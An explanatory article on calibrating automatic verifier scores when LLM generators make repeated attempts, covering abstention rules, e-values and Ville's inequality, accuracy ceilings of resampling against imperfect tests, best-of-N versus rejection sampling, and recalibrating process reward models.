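# Calibrating verifier scores over repeated attempts: when the evidence justifies releasing an answer

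## What a verifier score is and when it counts as evidence

A verifier is an automatic checker that scores a proposed answer. Developers of systems built on large language models rely on verifiers because the models make mistakes and another attempt usually costs little. A generator, the model or system that does the task, writes a candidate answer. The verifier scores it, and a rule then either releases it to the user or has the generator try again. Calibrating verifier scores over repeated attempts means working out how strongly a score indicates that an answer is correct once the generator has had several tries, so that the rule makes errors at a rate chosen in advance. The subject draws on two older fields, the theory of classifiers that may decline to answer, which began with C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s, and sequential statistics, the study of tests on data that arrive bit by bit.

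### The loop

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a loop in which, at each step t, a generator produces a candidate C_t and a verifier returns a score S_t. The release rule uses the task, all the candidates so far and their scores to decide whether to output C_t or continue. If the rule has released nothing by the maximum number of steps, the run ends and the system abstains. Each candidate also has a label Y_t, equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is unavailable to the rule during the run. Nearly all the difficulties in the subject arise because S_t is an imperfect guide to Y_t.

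For example, suppose the generator must write a function that checks whether a list of words follows the same pattern as a list of letters, so that "red, green, green" matches "a, b, b". The verifier runs 30 of the 100 tests, the visible ones, and its score is the share that the program passes. The other 70 are hidden and provide the ground truth, so a program is correct only if it passes all of them. A program that mishandles lists of unequal length might pass 29 of the 30 visible tests, for a score of 0.967, and still fail the hidden ones. Cho and Sun used this split in an experiment, and in one run on this task the score was 0.967 on all ten attempts even though every program was wrong.

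Unit tests are one kind of verifier. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) lists two others in common use: a language-model judge, which writes its score as text, and a process-reward model, which is trained to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. People tend to read all of these scores as probabilities of success, though nothing in how the verifiers are built makes the scores probabilities.

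### Three kinds of repetition

"The system checked it ten times" can describe three quite different situations.

The generator may produce many candidates for one task. Ten programs get ten scores, and each program is individually right or wrong. With more programs, it is more likely that at least one wrong program scores well, and picking the highest scorer selects for luck as well as quality.

The verifier may also judge one candidate many times, as when a judge model grades the same proof in ten separate calls. Averaging the ten grades reduces the random part of the judge's error but doesn't correct any mistake the judge makes on every call. Unit tests are the limiting case, since rerunning the same 30 deterministic tests on the same program returns the same score and adds no evidence.

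Finally, one run may contain many scored steps. An agent is a system that works through a task by a chain of actions, such as calls to software tools, and a verifier can score the chain after each action. In the setting that Sadhuka and colleagues study, the whole chain has one label, correct or incorrect, based on its final output. The score after step six also covers the first five steps, so successive scores depend heavily on one another. The number of scores is also unknown beforehand.

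Real systems combine multiple attempts, multiple steps per attempt, and multiple scores per step. For example, an agent might write three versions of a program, taking twenty steps for each, with a judge that scores every step five times. That produces 300 scores, but only three candidates and one task. Anyone who treats the 300 scores as independent evidence will be far too confident.

### Calibration and discrimination

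A score is calibrated when it equals the fraction of candidates with that score that are right, so 80% of the candidates that score 0.8 are right. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s that the score takes. The pass rate in the programming example is not calibrated. It is the fraction of tests passed, and a program that fails even one valid test has a bug, so the fraction of programs scoring 0.967 that are right may be close to zero.

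Discrimination is how well the scores separate right candidates from wrong ones. A verifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. If 60% of all candidates are right, a verifier that gives every candidate 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish right candidates from wrong ones. A verifier that gives 0.51 to every right candidate and 0.50 to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values separates them without error.

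Recalibration, or mapping raw scores to better probabilities, mostly improves calibration and does little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain why in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* A monotone recalibration, in which a higher raw score never maps to a lower probability, hardly changes the order of the candidates, and that order determines which ones pass as the threshold moves. In their experiments, temperature scaling, a one-parameter rescaling of a model's confidence, improved calibration but not ranking. With 30 visible tests, for example, there are only 31 possible scores, and all programs that pass every test share the top one. Changing that score from 1.0 to 0.7 may make it more accurate, but it doesn't help find the 30% that are wrong. For that, the verifier needs new information, such as more tests.

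Once a developer fixes a threshold, two rates describe how well it separates correct candidates from wrong ones. The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that pass, and the correct candidates that fail are false rejections. The false positive rate, or false acceptance rate, is the share of wrong candidates that pass. Suppose a verifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. On easy tasks, where 60 candidates in 100 are correct, 54 correct and 8 wrong candidates pass, so 13% of those that pass are wrong. On hard tasks, where 10 in 100 are correct, 9 correct and 18 wrong candidates pass, so two thirds of those that pass are wrong.

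The verifier is the same in both cases. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 90/20, or 4.5, whatever the odds were before, and on hard tasks they were low. The more often wrong answers also score high, the smaller this multiplier is and the weaker a high score is as evidence. If the false positive rate rose to 90%, the multiplier would fall to 1 and a pass would carry no information.

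### When to answer and when to abstain

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer. The classic treatment, Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derives an optimum rule for rejecting a case. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c. If a candidate answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for releasing it and c for abstaining. The system should therefore release the answer when p is greater than 1 − c and abstain otherwise. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form. The threshold is 0.9 when the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, and 0.6 when it is four tenths.

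Chow's rule requires the true p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, suppose a verifier gives 0.95 to candidates that are right only 70% of the time, and the loss is 1 for releasing a wrong answer and 0.1 for abstaining. The rule releases these candidates, with an average loss of 0.3 each, three times the loss from abstaining.

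Often nobody can put a number on how bad an abstention is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't need this number, which is to answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a target. Coverage is the usual name for the share of tasks the system answers, and selective risk is the usual name for the average loss on those tasks, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among released answers. A system that faces 200 tasks, answers 120 and gets 6 of those wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 5%.

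Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the verifier can distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, also lowers the error rate. Rabanser and Papernot calculate the best accuracy any ranking could achieve at each level of coverage. If the generator is right on 60% of tasks, a perfect ranking releases no errors up to 60% coverage. Beyond that it must release some wrong answers, so accuracy is at most 75% at 80% coverage and 60% at full coverage. Real verifiers fall below this limit, and monotone recalibration does little to improve them because accuracy at a given coverage depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration therefore matters a great deal when applying Chow's fixed bar, but rather little when adjusting a threshold on held-out data until the error rate is acceptable.

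Selective risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that get released. On the hard tasks above, selective risk was 67% and the false positive rate was 20%, so a guarantee on one does not carry over to the other. Users mostly care about selective risk, but the statistical tools below mostly bound something closer to the false positive rate.

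Chow's system can either answer or abstain. The loop can also try again, which changes the calculation of when to answer.

### P-values and repeated looks

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if some statement, the null hypothesis, were true. Formally, it is a number that falls at or below any level u with probability at most u when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that a candidate is wrong, so the p-value of a score is the share of wrong candidates that score at least as high. This is also the false positive rate of a threshold set at that score. If 5% of wrong programs pass all 30 visible tests, a perfect score has a p-value of 0.05. The chance that a program with a perfect score is wrong is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the generator is right, as the hard tasks showed.

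A rule that accepts a candidate whenever its p-value is at most 0.05 accepts 5% of wrong candidates. If the generator cannot solve a task, every candidate is wrong, and the chance that the rule rejects all of ten independent attempts is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The system therefore has about a 40% chance of releasing a wrong answer. That chance rises to about 64% with twenty attempts and 92% with fifty.

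Independence affects these figures less than one might hope. If the generator submitted the same program ten times, the chance would stay at 5%, and however the attempts depend on one another, it can't exceed 50%. Cho and Sun prove a lower bound that allows each attempt to build on earlier ones. If a wrong candidate has at least a chance c of passing at each step, whatever happened before, the probability of a false release within T steps is at least 1 − exp(−cT). For c = 0.05 and T = 10, this bound is 39%, and it approaches 100% as T grows.

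Experimental scientists call the same problem peeking. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a researcher who recomputes a p-value after each new subject and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. This practice is known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion" because in typical cases, such as the t-test, the researcher will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a verifier's scores can be calibrated in the usual sense and still give no bound on how often decisions based on them are wrong, and that checking after every step makes the problem worse.

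The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of attempts. With a permitted error of 0.05 and ten attempts, the system releases an answer only if its p-value is 0.005 or less. The correction is valid but suits repeated attempts poorly, partly because someone must fix their number in advance. The verifier may also be too coarse to reach the stricter threshold. If 1% of wrong programs pass all 30 tests, even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.01, so the system can never release an answer. The correction also treats each attempt separately, so nine near misses in a row add no evidence.

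### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a different measure of evidence, designed for accumulating evidence over time. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis, unlike p-values, where small values are. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain an e-value as the payoff of a bet. A statistician pays $1 for a ticket whose payout depends on the data and averages no more than $1 under the null hypothesis. If the ticket pays $20, either the statistician was lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

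For the verifier that passes 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, the ticket could pay $4.50 when a candidate passes and 12.5 cents when it fails. Each payoff is the result's probability for a correct candidate divided by its probability for a wrong one, which gives 0.9/0.2 for a pass and 0.1/0.8 for a failure. The average payoff for a wrong candidate is 0.2 × 4.50 + 0.8 × 0.125, which is exactly $1. Chugg and colleagues show that the ratio of a result's probability under some alternative to its probability under a single null distribution is always an e-value. They therefore regard e-values as a generalisation of this ratio, an older measure known as the likelihood ratio.

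The statistician starts with $1 and bets all of the current capital on a new ticket at each attempt, so the capital after t attempts is the product of the t payoffs per dollar. The terms of each ticket may depend on everything that has already happened, provided that, given that history, the ticket returns at most $1 per dollar on average under the null hypothesis. The running capital is then an e-process, which means that its average under the null hypothesis is at most $1 whenever the statistician stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only results already in.

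A list of e-values does not by itself have this property. For example, a $1 ticket that pays $20 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise is a fair bet. But if a bettor may buy a new ticket at each of ten attempts, count only the latest payoff and stop at the first win, the chance of ending on $20 is 40% and the average final payoff is about $8. This is the peeking problem again. A bettor who has to reinvest loses everything at the first blank ticket, so the chance of ever holding $20 is only the 5% chance of winning at the first attempt. All-or-nothing bets are therefore a poor choice in a long run because, as Ramdas and Wang note, no amount of later evidence can rebuild the product after a single zero.

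### Ville's inequality

E-processes are useful because of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so a rule that releases an answer only when the running total reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of releasing one under the null hypothesis, however many attempts the generator makes.

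Suppose a bettor stops as soon as the capital reaches $20, or after the last attempt if it never does. Given the past, each ticket returns on average at most its price, and the capital doesn't change after the bettor stops, so no stopping rule can raise the average final capital above the initial $1. Let q be the share of runs in which the capital reaches $20. Those runs contribute at least 20q to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because capital is never negative. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 1/20. This bound holds for every cap on the number of attempts, so it also holds with no cap.

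The same argument shows that the bound is loose when some runs end with money but less than $20, or overshoot $20, because the leftover or excess money also counts toward the average. The true error rate over a limited number of looks is therefore usually below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation to find lower thresholds for that case.

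A total that stays low is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a ticket that always pays exactly $1, which is a valid e-value but never grows, no matter how false the null hypothesis is. An abstention can thus mean that the AI system's answers were bad, or only that the bets were too conservative. When a rule multiplies evidence from several candidates, the null hypothesis has to be a statement about the whole run, for instance that the generator produces only wrong answers to this task. Refuting that statement gives reason to think the generator can solve the task, but it does not certify the particular candidate being scored when the total crosses the threshold.

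### Turning a p-value into a bet

Raw verifier scores are not fair bets, and often they yield at most a p-value. A p-value can be converted to an e-value with a betting function f that never increases as p rises and whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. Under the null hypothesis, an exact p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of f(p) equals that integral and f(p) is an e-value. If the p-value is conservative, meaning that it tends to be larger than an evenly spread one, the average is no larger, because f never increases. Using 1/p as the e-value fails because its average is infinite when p is evenly spread. Ramdas and Wang compare this conversion to choosing the best bet in hindsight.

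One such function is f(p) = 1/√p − 1, whose integral is 2 − 1 = 1. It turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 10 − 1 = 9, and a p-value of 0.05 into about 3.5. Neither alone reaches the 20 needed for release. A single attempt would need a p-value of about 0.002, which is stricter than the Bonferroni level for ten looks. But e-values multiply across attempts, so three attempts in a row at 0.05 take the total to 3.5, then 12, then 42, and the rule releases the answer at the third. A mediocre attempt with a p-value of 0.5 reduces the total, multiplying it by 0.41.

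Multiplying the evidence this way requires each p-value to be valid given what came before, and a generator can easily break that condition. Suppose a wrong program gets a lucky score with a p-value of 0.05, and the generator, seeing the good result, submits the same program twice more. The product reaches 42 because the same lucky score is counted three times. This doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, because the product isn't an e-process. Once the first score is known, the second and third are certain. Cho and Sun therefore place the main difficulty before the accumulation of evidence, in getting valid p-values from scores when each candidate depends on earlier ones.

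## Resampling code until the tests pass

Under the simplest release rule, the generator writes programs, the verifier runs the tests on each one, and the first program that passes is released. The rule keeps no running total of evidence across attempts. If the tests are imperfect, enough attempts will produce a program that passes, but the chance that it is right has an upper limit that further attempts cannot raise.

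### The accuracy ceiling

For a given task, let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the verifier's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. An attempt can end in three ways. The generator writes a right program that passes, with probability p·t, or a wrong program that passes, with probability (1 − p)·f, or a program that fails the tests. Only the first two lead to a release, so the chance that a released program is right is

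accuracy = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a sampled program is right with probability p = 0.3, a right program passes the tests with probability t = 0.95, and a wrong one passes with probability f = 0.10. Then 28.5% of attempts produce a right program that passes, and 7% produce a wrong one that passes. In total, 35.5% of attempts end in a release, and about 80% of the released programs (28.5/35.5) are right.

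The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If the attempts are independent, each one has a 28.5% chance of a right release and a 7% chance of a wrong one, regardless of earlier rejections. The released program is therefore right 80% of the time, whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the full result for a run capped at N attempts. If s is the chance that any one attempt passes, here 0.355, the probability of releasing a right answer is (p·t/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor is the ceiling on this probability. Only the second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, depends on N.

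| Maximum attempts | Right release | Wrong release | Abstention | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 14.4% | 26.8% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% | 80.3% |

More attempts turn abstentions into releases, at a constant ratio of about four correct releases to one wrong one. Selective risk therefore stays at 19.7%, but the chance that the run ends in a wrong release almost triples. A developer who counts only correct answers sees the results improve steadily to about 80% and then level off.

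A pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by t/f, here 9.5, so the ceiling depends heavily on the task. With the same tests, the ceiling is 33% when p = 0.05 and 9% when p = 0.01. If the generator can't solve the task at all, every release is wrong. These figures assume that the generator starts afresh each time. If it reads the failed tests and revises its program, p and f change as it goes, and the formula no longer applies.

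### Weak and strong models on the same tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on accuracy from resampling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with each task's original unit tests as the verifier. Extended versions of the collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, supplied many more tests for the ground-truth check. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct, which is the accuracy that resampling would reach with unlimited attempts.

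One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would come back as 2. The original tests contained only integers, and the program passed them all.

The ceiling rose almost linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy, meaning how often its first attempt is right. Weak models therefore passed the tests less often, and their passing programs were more often wrong. Several had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. The ceilings of the weakest models are less certain because these models never produced a passing program for some tasks. Command Light, a small model, still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

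Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is the selective risk. It falls as models get stronger. Iyengar reanalysed their HumanEval samples using f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that f rises, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. The formula shows how both findings can hold. Suppose every right program passes, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85% (figures chosen only for illustration). The weak model's ceiling is then 88% and the strong model's 95%, even though a pass is much stronger evidence that a program is right when the weak model wrote it.

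The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are easy by current standards, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The gap between passing tests and doing the job has persisted. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers can object to style as well as bugs, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many changes were wrong.

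### When errors carry a cost

Many studies of resampling count only right answers, so they score a wrong release the same as an abstention. Stroebl and colleagues instead gave each right release a reward of 1, each wrong release a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and each abstention nothing. They replayed the HumanEval samples 1,000 times in random order for every limit up to 200 attempts. The best limit was often below ten, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong release, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

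The ceiling formula alone cannot produce a limit of five attempts. On one task with a ceiling of 80%, a release earns 0.80 on average and loses 0.20 times the penalty, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is below about 4. This calculation is the same for every attempt, so the best policy is either to continue until something passes or never to start.

The mix of tasks explains this. Stroebl and colleagues modeled two kinds of task, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets those right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, an attempt gains 0.84 on average on an easy task and loses 0.09 on a hard one. After one rejection, the chance that the task is easy is still 17%, which is enough to justify a second attempt.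 After two rejections the chance is 3%, and a third attempt loses more than it gains on average. Failed attempts are therefore evidence that the task is hard, but the rule of releasing the first program that passes doesn't use this evidence.

The share of wrong releases rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain the difference.

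### The ROC curve and its bottom-left corner

Unit tests that return only pass or fail have one t and one f. A verifier that gives a score has a different pair for each threshold, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f across all thresholds. Lowering the threshold moves along the curve from the bottom left, where almost nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does.

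In *ROC-n-reroll* (2025; ICLR 2026), Dorner, Chen and colleagues study two ways of using such a score. Rejection sampling draws candidates until one reaches the threshold, as in the rule above. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates, N, and releases the one with the highest score. They prove that for a single question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on p and the ROC curve, so two verifiers with the same curve give the same results even if they work differently.

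For rejection sampling, accuracy depends on the verifier only through t/f, the slope of the line from the origin to the chosen point on the curve. The average number of attempts is 1/(p·t + (1 − p)·f), or 2.8 in the example. If the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, raising the threshold never lowers this slope. Accuracy therefore improves or stays the same as the average number of attempts grows.

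As the threshold rises, the point moves towards the origin and the slope of the line approaches the curve's slope there, m. The accuracy then approaches m·p / (m·p + 1 − p). With p = 0.3, this limit is 90% for a slope of 20 and 98% for a slope of 100. Pass-or-fail tests give only one point between the two corners, so the curve is straight from the origin to that point. In the example, its slope there is 9.5 and the limit is again 80%.

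Resampling can avoid the ceiling only if some right candidates score higher than every wrong one, so that the curve starts above the origin. A threshold between the highest wrong score and the highest right score then has f = 0 and t above 0, so every released answer is right and the average number of attempts is finite.

### Rejection sampling against best-of-N

Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate gets the top score. Consider one particular candidate. It is wrong with probability 1 − p. Let F be the share of wrong candidates that outscore it, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Another random candidate scores lower with probability ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)), where T(F) is the height of the ROC curve at F. All N − 1 others must score lower, and any of the N candidates could be the winner. The accuracy is therefore

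1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

With a perfect verifier, this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one candidate is right. As N grows, the high powers of ψ make all but the smallest values of F negligible, so the same corner of the curve determines the outcome. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N and rejection sampling have the same limit.

Rejection sampling needs fewer attempts than best-of-N to reach about the same accuracy. With the example tests, rejection sampling gets 80% accuracy from an average of 2.8 attempts. Best-of-3, with ties broken at random, gets 59%, and best-of-N needs about ten attempts to get to 79%. Rejection sampling stops as soon as a program passes, so it makes further attempts only when earlier ones fail, whereas best-of-3 always makes three. The paper proves that for a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is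 at least as accurate as best-of-N whenever its average number of attempts equals N.

Best-of-N still has practical advantages. The compute it needs is known in advance and all its candidates can run in parallel, while an unlucky run of rejection sampling may go on for a long time. Stopping early also seems to save a moderate amount on hard tasks. In simulations with CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first program to pass saved 5% to 25% of the budget, with about the same success rate.

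Best-of-N can also get worse with more attempts, but only if the curve is not concave. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse bell-shaped score distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the highest scores eventually belong to wrong answers, and accuracy falls towards zero. The crossover comes at roughly exp(d² / 2g²) candidates, where d is the gap between the two averages and g the gap between the two standard deviations. With d = 1 and g = 0.5, that is about seven candidates. With d = 1 and g = 0.25, it is about 3,000, so a developer who tested up to a hundred might not notice the problem.

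Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results at small budgets can't reliably predict results at large ones. Small-budget results depend on the top right of the verifier's ROC curve, large-budget results depend on the bottom left, and the two corners can have almost unrelated shapes. For any pattern of improvement up to a given budget, some verifiers that fit it reach perfect accuracy as the budget grows, while others fall to zero. Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out this fall, but accuracy may still stop improving right after that budget.

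The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models both to answer questions and to judge the answers on a scale from 0 to 10. The first experiments drew 1,000 answers to each of a few questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The formulas predicted accuracy closely, but the ROC curves and the simulated runs came from the same answers. The close fit therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the formulas can predict accuracy on a new question. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for all the verifiers up to three candidates and then diverged.

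They then ran both methods on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500, which has 500 harder problems, and capped rejection sampling at 25 attempts. The theorems apply to one question at a time, but the pattern also held on average across questions. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of attempts, and best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at small budgets but differed noticeably at larger ones.

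### What a stricter verifier costs

The ceiling depends on the verifier, so one response is to improve the verifier or raise its threshold. The formula supports this, since cutting f from 0.10 to 0.02 in the example raises the ceiling from 80% to 95%, and at f = 0 the ceiling disappears. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument because a checker that accepts only valid proofs has no false positives.

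Stricter checks usually reject more right answers too. Suppose a higher threshold reduces f, the share of wrong answers that pass, to 0.01 and t, the share of right answers that pass, to 0.5. The ceiling on the accuracy of released answers rises to 96%, and the average run takes 6.4 attempts instead of 2.8. With plenty of attempts, rejecting right answers only makes runs longer. With a cap of three, the higher threshold releases a right answer in 38% of runs and a wrong one in 2%, compared with 59% and 14% for the original threshold. The better threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

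Iyengar observed this trade-off on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model scored each code change by its estimated probability of being correct. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct changes and the agent could not try again. In these experiments, a planning method that chose thresholds from a small labelled sample used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

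Adding tests carries a similar risk, because a faulty test can reject correct programs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, added 430,215 correctness tests to a collection of competitive programming problems. They found new failures hard to interpret, since the test could be invalid, the solution mislabelled or the problem unsuitable. They kept a new test only if human solutions agreed on its output, and their filters cut the collection from 12,275 problems to 2,723.

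False rejections do much more harm when they are systematic. OpenAI notes that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because their writers meant to check one specific change, not every valid solution. If such a test rejects every correct program the generator can write, t is zero for that task and only wrong programs can pass. A high average t across many tasks can hide such tasks.

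Adding tests also helps less when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines coding tasks with a false premise, where a model writes the tests used to choose among 64 candidates. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the failure rate unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 percentage points on MBPP, because the model that wrote the extra tests was working under the same premise.

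A threshold that works well for one generator may not work for another. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of a large and a small Llama model on mathematics problems, using 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's under 16 of the 19. The difference vanished once each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its right answers passed. This adjustment requires scores, so it isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests.

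The hardest part of putting the reply into practice is knowing that f is close to zero. Even if none of 300 independent wrong candidates passes, f could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level. An f of 1% would put the ceiling at 98% on a task with p = 0.3 and t = 0.95, but at 49% on a task that the generator gets right once in a hundred attempts.

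## Turning scores into probabilities, and why repeated attempts undo it

If a verifier's numerical score matched the probability that a candidate answer is right, a developer could use it directly in Chow's rule for when to answer. But raw scores can be far from that probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) examined a reward model trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers. Where its raw score, read as a probability, was 0.90, only 47% of answers were right.

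Recalibration replaces each raw score with the past success rate of candidates with similar scores. It requires candidates that someone has already checked for correctness, but sometimes a small number is enough. In the same paper, recalibrating with 100 labels cut another verifier's average error on reasoning steps from 7.3 to 1.1 percentage points. A single recalibration also worked across several subjects. It didn't work for code, because a model that reads a program without running it can't detect an edge case that makes the program fail a hidden test.

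### Fitting one curve

Isotonic regression is a common way to recalibrate scores. Suppose a developer sorts 500 checked candidates by score into five groups of 100, and the shares of correct candidates, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, are 20%, 50%, 30%, 60% and 90%. A higher score should never mean a lower probability, so the method merges the second and third groups and gives both 40%. The full method starts with each candidate as its own group and merges neighbouring groups that are out of order until the shares never fall as the score rises. The result is a step function that converts any new score into a probability.

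The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. A low error doesn't show that the scores separate right candidates from wrong ones.

### Process reward models and their optimism

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, recalibrated process reward models, which score a solution after each step. An unfinished solution has no answer to mark right or wrong, so they defined its success probability as the chance that the generator, continuing from that point, reaches a correct final answer. This chance depends on the generator, since a strong model may correctly complete an unfinished solution that a weak one would get wrong, but the process reward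 model gives the unfinished solution the same score whichever generator continues it.

To estimate the true chances, they had each generator write eight solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH training set. They cut off every solution after each step and had the generator finish the fragment eight times. If three of the eight continuations were right, the fragment's estimated success probability was 3/8.

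The scores were far too high, especially for weak generators and hard problems. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main process reward model in the study. The MATH500 problems resemble those used for calibration, while the 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, are much harder.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
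|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

Nearly all of the error on AIME was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, predictions that were too high accounted for 97% of the total squared error.

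The improvement on AIME is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B gets only 0.4% of its AIME attempts right, so a verifier that always predicted failure would be almost perfectly calibrated. When Park and colleagues gave every bin equal weight, however few predictions it held, the error on AIME after calibration was still between 13 and 40 points. So the rare high predictions, which would lead a system to release an answer, were still unreliable.

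### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues retrained a small part of the process reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of each fragment's success probability, rather than fitting a curve to the scores. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate because the true probability should fall below it only one time in ten.

The training loss produces these quantiles by charging different prices for errors in each direction. For the quantile at level β, if the prediction is r and the measured success rate is p, the loss is

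β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size. Raising r slightly increases the penalty by 0.9 per unit in cases where p is below r and reduces it by 0.1 per unit in cases where p is above r. These effects balance when p is below r in 10% of cases, so r is the 10% quantile of p.

This method had lower calibration error than isotonic regression, temperature scaling and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. The simpler methods helped when a process reward model's scores were too high by a similar amount everywhere, as with the weakest generators on MATH500, but they did poorly on AIME. They convert a score of 0.9 to the same probability on every problem, whereas the retrained model also takes into account the problem and how far the solution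 has progressed.

### How many attempts to buy

A success probability p can set the number of attempts for each problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer, 1 − (1 − p)^N, reaches a target C when the generator makes

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. If the verifier reports 0.99 for a problem whose true p is 0.1, the rule buys one attempt instead of 44.

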